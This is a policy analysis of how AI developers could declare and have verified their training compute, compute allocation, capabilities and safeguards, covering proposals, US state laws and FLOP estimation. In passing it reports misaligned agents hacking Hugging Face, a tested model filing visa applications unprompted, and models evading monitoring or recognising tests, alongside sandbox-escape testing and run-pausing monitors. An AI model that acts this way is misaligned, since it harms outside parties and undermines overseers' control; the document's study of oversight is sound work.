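A government can also demand the files from companies under its own jurisdiction. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress in September 2025. The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever material a new testing programme needs. This material "may include" the code, the training data, the weights and detailed information about training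 and architecture. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release its system.

The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

The testing would be classified, but the bill has no rules on where the department may keep a developer's files, who may copy them or when it must delete them. Over time, one department could collect the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The bill also doesn't require developers to file commitments to their records during training. If officials requested a record six months after a run ended, they would have no independent way to tell whether the developer had edited it since. Hashes filed during the run would have solved that problem with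 very little effort, without giving the department files that spies could steal.

### What nobody has built yet

Shavit presents his scheme as a high-level design and a list of open problems. When he wrote, other researchers had already found ways to make false records pass the original proof-of-learning checks, and he thought there might be "a long way to go" before a method was both efficient and hard to fool. Keeping enough information to repeat a run is also technically difficult. He saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to the data a model generates during reinforcement learning, a gap that matters more now that this stage of training has grown.

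Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. The missing pieces include small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and tests that detect code or data designed to fool a partial rerun. They expect that a state could get around the technical checks, whether built into chips or attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

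Scher and colleagues also describe verification research as "nascent". They believe current methods of monitoring chips remotely probably have security holes, which is one reason their treaty puts inspectors on site. The working draft is at version 0.2, and its author published it partly so that experts would point out mistakes. These proposals come from a small circle of researchers. Baker and colleagues draw on Shavit, and the working draft's author thanks both Baker and Scher for comments. Their agreement on the general design is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

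Developers could still start with the first half of the procedure. Shavit suggests that companies keep records of their large runs and publish the hashes now, while conceding that this wouldn't prove they had trained nothing else. A company that hashed its checkpoints this year and kept the files could open them to a verifier once a secured cluster existed. If it hashed nothing until then, the verifier couldn't tell whether the records of its earlier runs were the originals.

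## The case for declaring all of a company's computing use

A training record, however complete, covers only the runs a developer declares. Supporters of a wider declaration think too much computing happens outside those runs. Larsen and Dean list four kinds of computing that make AI more capable: training better models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and using the company's own models to help with any of these. A training-run declaration covers the first and mostly omits the other three, including the work of AI agents that write code and launch experiments.

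The declared run may also be only a small part of a company's computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, compares about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to Anthropic's computing. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would account for about 5% of that. A verifier could confirm everything on the form without learning how the company used the other 95%.

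### What an auditor would have to establish

Lifland wants companies to start "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when they develop AI of a given capability. As a first step, he proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company divided its computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the visible computing is used as the company claims and that none is hidden.

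He argues that almost any rule short of switching off the chips needs both checks. If a regulator refused to approve a training run, the company could run it anyway under a false label, such as "serving customers", or on a cluster that the auditors don't know about. A rule that makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research is even harder to check. The auditors would have to confirm that no internal job uses the model and that no copy sold to customers is doing research that the company later brings back in-house.

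This is a good argument for making auditors account for all the chips, but a weaker one for making companies report percentages by purpose. To enforce a ban on large runs, an auditor needs to know that none of the other jobs was a large run, but not whether a small job was safety research or customer service. Lifland, who rates his confidence in his arguments as "medium", has a second argument that does require the percentages.

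### Unused software progress

If a rule delays training runs but doesn't restrict research on algorithms, data and training methods, improvements from that research accumulate unused. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". Once the regulator approves a run, the company can apply all the improvements at once, and capabilities may jump. In the meantime, China could steal the improvements, or they could spread to other developers.

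As a hypothetical example, if better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a run of 10^26 FLOP delayed by 16 months would achieve what would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP before the delay. The run declaration would show 10^26 FLOP with or without the delay.

A real example came soon after Lifland wrote, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out the steps that Anthropic, which he heads, is taking to slow down. The company postponed the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. A run declaration would give the January start date, but not how much computing went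 into research in the meantime.

Others have recommended slowing research itself. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, finds significant downsides in pausing training runs for six months and proposes instead capping the total compute companies use for internal research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that slowing down is worthwhile, but if it becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research.

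Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a proposed US–China deal under which both countries would slow software progress while building up enormous amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, all those chips would be available for a sudden burst of research. A company that had moved its chips from research to customer service could likewise move them back. Frequent and honest disclosures would at least reveal the switch quickly.

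### How the disclosure would work

Larsen and Dean's design begins with a database of every job on the company's chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours used, plus further details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; any jobs or AI agents that it started; the agent that started it, if there was one |
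| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model; amount of text in tokens; transcript; whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the material feeds into training; any AI research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; tokens; transcript; the job that it monitors |

The company would not log transcripts where it has promised not to retain the text, so an auditor would know less about those jobs.

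These fields would help auditors check rules that they couldn't check from a run declaration alone. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research into more capable ones, and it wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A run declaration could give the date training ended, but to check whether the company then waited, an auditor would also need to know which model each internal job used, when the job ran and what research it launched.

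Next, the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Companies use several types of chip, and a bad conversion ratio can distort the result even if every log entry is true. For example, a company might do its research on 100,000 new chips and serve customers on 200,000 H100s. If one new chip equals three H100s, research takes 60% of the computing. If the company counts it as two, research appears to take 50%. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

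The company then uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities, and estimates how much of its hardware was idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

Larsen and Dean want a false report to have consequences. They would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move it into financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to order more internal checks, though executives could still lie, or staff could hide work from them.

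### What the example split shows

Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
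| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2% is described in one place as part of the 19%, but the column adds up to 100% only if the two are counted separately. Adding the 2% to the research figure gives 66% for capabilities before the change, compared with 20% afterwards.

If the company trained one model with 5% of its computing, its training-run declaration would list the same FLOP, dates and cluster whether the rest of its capabilities work used 61% or 15%. The allocation report would show a verifier the difference, and two consecutive reports would show whether that share was rising or falling. Allocation reports wouldn't show the size of any single run or the data it used.

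Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That estimate depends on forecasts about AI research and on accurate reporting.

### How much a 6% error could hide

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to game the figures. They worry most about companies outsourcing capabilities work or labelling it as something else. Either can happen without anyone deciding to lie, if staff learn which labels keep the reported number low.

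Larsen and Dean argue that further auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their judgement of how well a proposed system would withstand attack, and is not based on a trial audit. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

Suppose the 6% refers to all of a company's computing. For a company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, it would come to 72,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform:

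- about 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day;
- about 3.5 × 10^25 in a two-week reporting period, more than three times the EU threshold;
- 10^26 in about 40 days;
- about 9 × 10^26 in a year, enough for nine runs of 10^26.

A company could therefore train a model at the 10^26 mark over three reporting periods while staying within the margin of error in each, if the hidden chips were connected well enough to work on one model. As companies add chips, they will be able to hide larger runs within the same 6%.

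Whether an error of 6 percentage points is acceptable depends on the rule. Under a 15% cap, a company that used the whole margin of error would put 21% of its computing into capabilities. That is well over the cap, but still about two-thirds less than the 66% in the example. For a ban on undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, the same error is far too large. An allocation report is therefore better suited to limiting a company's overall research than to finding one secret model.

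### Separating safety work from capabilities work

The percentages depend on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, which even the proposal's supporters find difficult. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all publish through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* said a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two. Companies know more about their work than regulators do, and most research probably involves both safety and capabilities. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

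At that time, the group proposed making companies publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety research. An auditor would then mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real models.

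Larsen and Dean would instead count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but under a cap it would also discourage safety research that happens to make models more useful.

Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the computing outside that category were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 26%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that a project was mislabelled, so the auditor should be able to read the underlying code.

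### Commercial secrets and the companies' response

An allocation report reveals part of a company's strategy. Rivals could see how much computing it was devoting to future models rather than to current customers, and they might infer from a sudden change that a large run had begun. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to share such figures voluntarily because it is against their competitive interest.

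Some of this information is already public, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to work out how Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27%, and training, research and internal use took at least about 66%. These are shares of spending over six months and don't separate safety from capabilities, but they weaken the claim that a rough split must stay secret. Fortnightly figures would reveal more, and a company could give those to an auditor in confidence. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification.

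Publication could also create legal problems if competitors used the figures to coordinate a slowdown. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law might treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output. A company that discloses its own figures hasn't made such an agreement, but a government mandate would be safer than a private arrangement among rivals.

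Companies have so far proposed measures other than declaring all their computing use. La Nación lists five principles for legislation from Amodei's essay, and none is a duty to report compute allocation. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text. That would help measure progress after a model exists, but it would not show how much computing went into the next one.

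Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic's delay, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted some form of embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. If Anthropic's evaluators could read a complete log of its computing jobs, they could check the January start date and the 14-day wait.

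## The case for declaring capabilities and safeguards

An allocation report could show that a company puts two-thirds of its computing into research, but not whether the resulting models can help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters of declaring capabilities and safeguards think the public cares most about the second question. They want a developer to tell the verifier what its model can do, what harm it could cause and what the company has done to prevent that harm. The developer would not declare most of the training inputs.

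The case for declaring capabilities and safeguards grew stronger in July 2026, when misaligned OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A declaration of the compute, dates and cluster behind those agents could have been completely accurate without giving any hint of the attack. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since cut its training clusters off from the internet and now monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where they run. An official trying to prevent a repeat would want to know about those measures and how well they work.

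Declaring capabilities and safeguards would also require companies to disclose less of what they most want to protect. A rival could immediately use stolen training code, whereas developers already publish many test results in "system cards" when they release a model.

### Inputs as a proxy for risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of input-based rules. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

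A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, then in two years a run just under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^26 FLOP today. Letting a model work longer on each answer can also improve its results without adding to the training total.

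Other critics object to regulating models one at a time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead, with a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. A company's security and internal use of AI affect many models at once, so a single-run declaration is an awkward place to report them. A regularly updated account of the whole company's safety practices would suit this approach better.

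Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), but they accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and would not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. They would use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve testing. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A regulator who waited for test results would learn of the run only once it was well under way or finished.

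The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Hooker's objection is strongest against a rule that treats a FLOP figure as a measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler don't want such a rule. The remaining dispute is whether a developer that has crossed the threshold should have to declare its compute and other inputs, or only what the model can do and how the company controls it. Three American states have chosen the second option.

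### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to produce recommendations. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 seeks to implement the report's recommendations, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch".

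The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires four kinds of disclosure:

- A large developer publishes a safety framework. It describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its own internal use of models.
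- Every covered developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a model, or before. The basic items are mostly product information, such as languages and intended uses. A large developer adds summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
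- Every covered developer reports a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

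The internal-use summaries cover models that the EU's rules may miss, because large developers in California must report on models that only their own staff use. But they must summarise "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send.

New York and Illinois followed California's template. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some Illinois duties start a year later. The table compares the statutes, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

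| What the developer must report | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | No | No | No |
| Where training took place | No | No, only office addresses | No, only office addresses |
| Dates of training | No, only the release date | No, only the release date | No, only the release date |
| Training data | No | No | No |
| Capabilities and risks | Summary of risk assessments at release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
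| Safeguards | Published framework | Same, but "in detail" | Published framework, from 2028 |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Owners and contact persons | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

None of the three laws therefore requires a developer to report the compute, location, dates or data of a training run. (A separate California law, AB 2013, does require developers to publish a summary of their training data.)

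The laws' 10^26 threshold determines who has to report, so every developer near it has to estimate its compute, but none has to show the estimate to the state. If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and wrongly estimates the total at 9 × 10^25, it files nothing, and officials have no figure to question. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law does require it to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

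New York could fill this gap without a new law. A large developer may not develop or operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which must contain whatever information the supervising office requires. The office could ask for the compute estimate in that statement, along with the company's address. It can also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would serve safety and transparency.

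### Who checks the reports

Supporters and critics disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), finds "no systematic way to verify compliance" and expects the state to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

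The text of the law supports the critics. It bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the reporting sections don't provide for inspections or audits, so the state has few ways to find lies itself and mostly depends on others to expose them. An honest mistake is also not a violation if the statement was reasonable at the time.

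The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with their reporting duties and their own frameworks. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published, but the company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The company must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a "first" and finds no equivalent in California or New York.

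The audit should make companies' declarations more accurate. If a company publicly claims that outside experts tested a model, an auditor can check that claim against the experts' contract and results. The audit would do much less to make declarations complete, because the law requires an audit of the company's compliance with safety and reporting rules, not an account of everything its chips did. A developer that hid a whole training run would probably hide it from the auditor too.

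There is little evidence on how these laws work in practice. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues still consider it debatable which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to expand its capacity to test models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report is informed but not fully detached, since some of its writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the filings.

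The state might hear too little partly because of how an incident is defined. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might not meet any of these conditions.

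### Safety cases during a training run

The state laws tie their main report to a model's release, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage before then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that Belfield would borrow from nuclear regulation. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

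OpenAI published guidelines on what should go into such a document. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describe most of the contents:

- Training. The developer cleans its training tasks so that they don't reward a model for cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and sets thresholds for blocking it.
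- Containment. Testers try to break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the model works, using checkpoints from the run itself. They also attack every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- Monitoring. A live system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a member of staff. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
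- Records. The developer stores transcripts of what its agents did in a form that nobody can edit afterwards.
- Downstream uses. The developer can trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into another model's training data.
- Approval. Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run.

A verifier could check many of these claims without seeing the model's weights or architecture. For example, if a developer declares that unanswered alerts pause a run within ten minutes, an inspector can pick unanswered alerts from the log and check when the chips stopped. Transcripts that nobody can edit would serve much the same purpose as the cryptographic commitments in Shavit's scheme. They would also reveal much about a company's training tasks, so this part of the declaration would need the same protection as other technical secrets.

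For now, the reviewers work for OpenAI or sit on its board. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, with oversight from a board committee. The September guidelines would also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. These controls are sensible, but a safety case becomes a declaration only when an outside verifier receives it. A regulator could require a copy before the run continues, which would add little writing for the company.

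The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a government would receive no safety case during pre-training, which may last months. It would not know when to expect the first one unless the developer had also declared the training dates.

### Limits on capability instead of compute

OpenAI has also suggested replacing compute with a threshold based on capability. The idea builds on the company's own policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires adequate safeguards before release for a system that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology, and further safeguards during development for one that reaches "Critical" capability. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all developers agree on capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The Greek news site InfoCom's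 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

The main measure would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. This is a serious disadvantage for a form that somebody has to check. An outsider who knows how many chips a run used, and for how long, can at least estimate its FLOP. Perplexity might complement the compute threshold but is not ready to replace it.

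### Controls and incidents in federal policy

The federal government has moved in the same direction. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House, and on 3 December 2026 they met officials to set dates for carrying it out. The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to check the safety of its models. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce alignment controls for their models, including controls to prevent "unexpected" access to computer systems. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

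None of these milestones involves telling the government about a training run. An external auditor might see such information, but the published commitments don't specify what the auditor must examine or report to officials.

The government has also demanded reports of incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form while the company was testing it, one in May and 19 in August. The White House's AI task force then said that all AI companies had a national security obligation to disclose and repair such incidents. However, its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The government learned of the May application about five months afterwards, and even a prompt report would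 have come only after the model had acted.

A declaration could also state how much of the work of building a model is done by AI. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would address a gap that Singer and colleagues identify in California's law, which they think will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. California's internal-use summaries could cover this, but only where a company's own assessment treats it as a catastrophic risk. A direct question would be more reliable, and a company that logged which agents launched which computing jobs, as Larsen and Dean propose, would have records to support its answer.

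Governments have also begun to ask for capability disclosures internationally. In November 2026, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories agree to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. The Canadian news site BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not.

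## Whether compute totals can be stated and checked

Any rule with a compute threshold needs a compute total, whether or not the developer has to report it. Developers can estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware they used, though Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are only approximate. The two estimates start from different facts about the run, so a verifier who has both can learn much more than from the total alone.

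### Counting from the model

When a model reads a token, each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. That costs about twice as much, or four operations. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
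- P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token.
- D is the number of training tokens, counted again each time the model rereads them. One of the European Commission's examples has only 61 billion tokens of data, but the model reads them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The easiest mistake is to use the wrong P. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if P counts only the active parameters, just under the EU threshold, and 3.2 × 10^26 if it counts all of them, above both the EU and American thresholds. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers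 the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

The formula also omits the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This omission usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues give a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%, but only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that a small model of 259 million parameters took 27.9 chip-hours to train on passages of 512 tokens and 83.4 chip-hours to train on the same number of tokens in passages of about 32,000.

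The Commission's guidelines seem to contain a mistake in their test for when this extra work is negligible. The test compares the model's number of parameters with one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. The 259-million-parameter model passes easily even at 32,000 tokens, yet its training time tripled. The Commission probably meant the model's width (the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers), which is far smaller than its parameter count.

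### Counting from the hardware

The hardware estimate multiplies what the chips could have done by the share of it that they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, as a fraction of that peak.

The peak speed H depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally whatever its format, so the format doesn't change what C means. But a verifier who assumes 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit will use half the correct peak speed and calculate half the correct total.

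Utilisation (U) is the hardest entry to judge from outside, because it depends on the model as well as the chips. In *LinMix* (2026), two designs of about 100 million parameters trained on the same 3.2 billion tokens, and one took 1.5 times as many chip-hours as the other. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models with 4, 16 and 32 experts against single-expert models of matched size and training length. The multi-expert models typically needed 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many chip-hours, respectively. These are small academic models, but they show why one utilisation figure won't suit every design.

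### Two real models

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the figures needed to try both formulas on Trinity Large, an open model from the American start-up Arcee AI. The model has 13 billion active parameters, and the company pre-trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. VentureBeat adds that pre-training took 33 days and that the chips were roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's previous generation. The Commission puts the 16-bit peak of an H100, from that previous generation, at 989 trillion operations per second, so the B300's would be about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, though this is a rough figure and not the manufacturer's specification.

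*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, estimates the compute of the model's 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, while the simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24. The chips used to train it belong to the same generation as the H100, so the table uses the H100's peak throughput for them.

| | Trinity Large (2026) | Apertus 70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
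| Training tokens | 17 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Compute from the model | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 1.6 million | About 6 million |
| Compute if the chips had run at full speed | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | About 11% | About 32% |

Apertus falls in the usual range of 20 to 60%, but Trinity falls outside it, and an official applying that range would have sent Arcee questions. There are several innocent explanations. The chips were new and had recurrent faults, early versions of the software didn't fully support them, and the model is an unusually sparse mixture of experts. The first few attempts at the run also failed, and the 33 days may or may not include them.

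A form also has to ask for the number format and the date of any change. Arcee began with an 8-bit format for much of the computation and switched to a 16-bit one when it restarted the run. If the official used the 8-bit peak speed by mistake, utilisation would appear to be about 6%.

A declaration also has to specify which chip-hours it counts. The figure of 6 million chip-hours for Apertus excludes failures and downtime. Its developers estimate that a realistic run, including overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which would lower utilisation to about 21%.

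The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. If an official applied that assumption to Apertus's 6 million chip-hours, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold, when the real total was about a third below the threshold. A form that collects chip-hours but not utilisation could therefore lead officials to count an honest developer's model as over the threshold when it is not.

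### Understating the total by half

Nothing suggests that Arcee misreported anything, but its figures illustrate what a false total would involve. Suppose the company had declared 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half the real amount. If the form asked only for the total, it would contain nothing to contradict this. But if it also asked for the terms in both formulas, Arcee would have to falsify at least one of the first two entries below and at least one of the last three.

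| Entry | Real figure | Figure that fits the false total | Others who know the real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 6.5 billion | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Training tokens | 17 trillion | 8.5 trillion | DatologyAI, which prepared the data |
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,024 | Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster, and the chip supplier |
| Days of pre-training | 33 | 16.5 | Prime Intellect |
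| Utilisation | 11% | 6% | Perhaps Prime Intellect |

Most of these lies would be risky because the weights are public and NVIDIA gives the number of chips on its website. A false number of chips or days would also require a false energy figure. Apertus's developers estimate that their run used 5 gigawatt-hours by multiplying 4,096 chips by 560 watts and 90 days, so halving any one of those numbers would halve the estimate.

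A developer that keeps its weights secret and owns its data centre can understate its compute more easily. It can declare half the true token count, which few people outside the company know, and half the true utilisation, which could still fall in the usual range. That range is wide enough to hide a threefold understatement.

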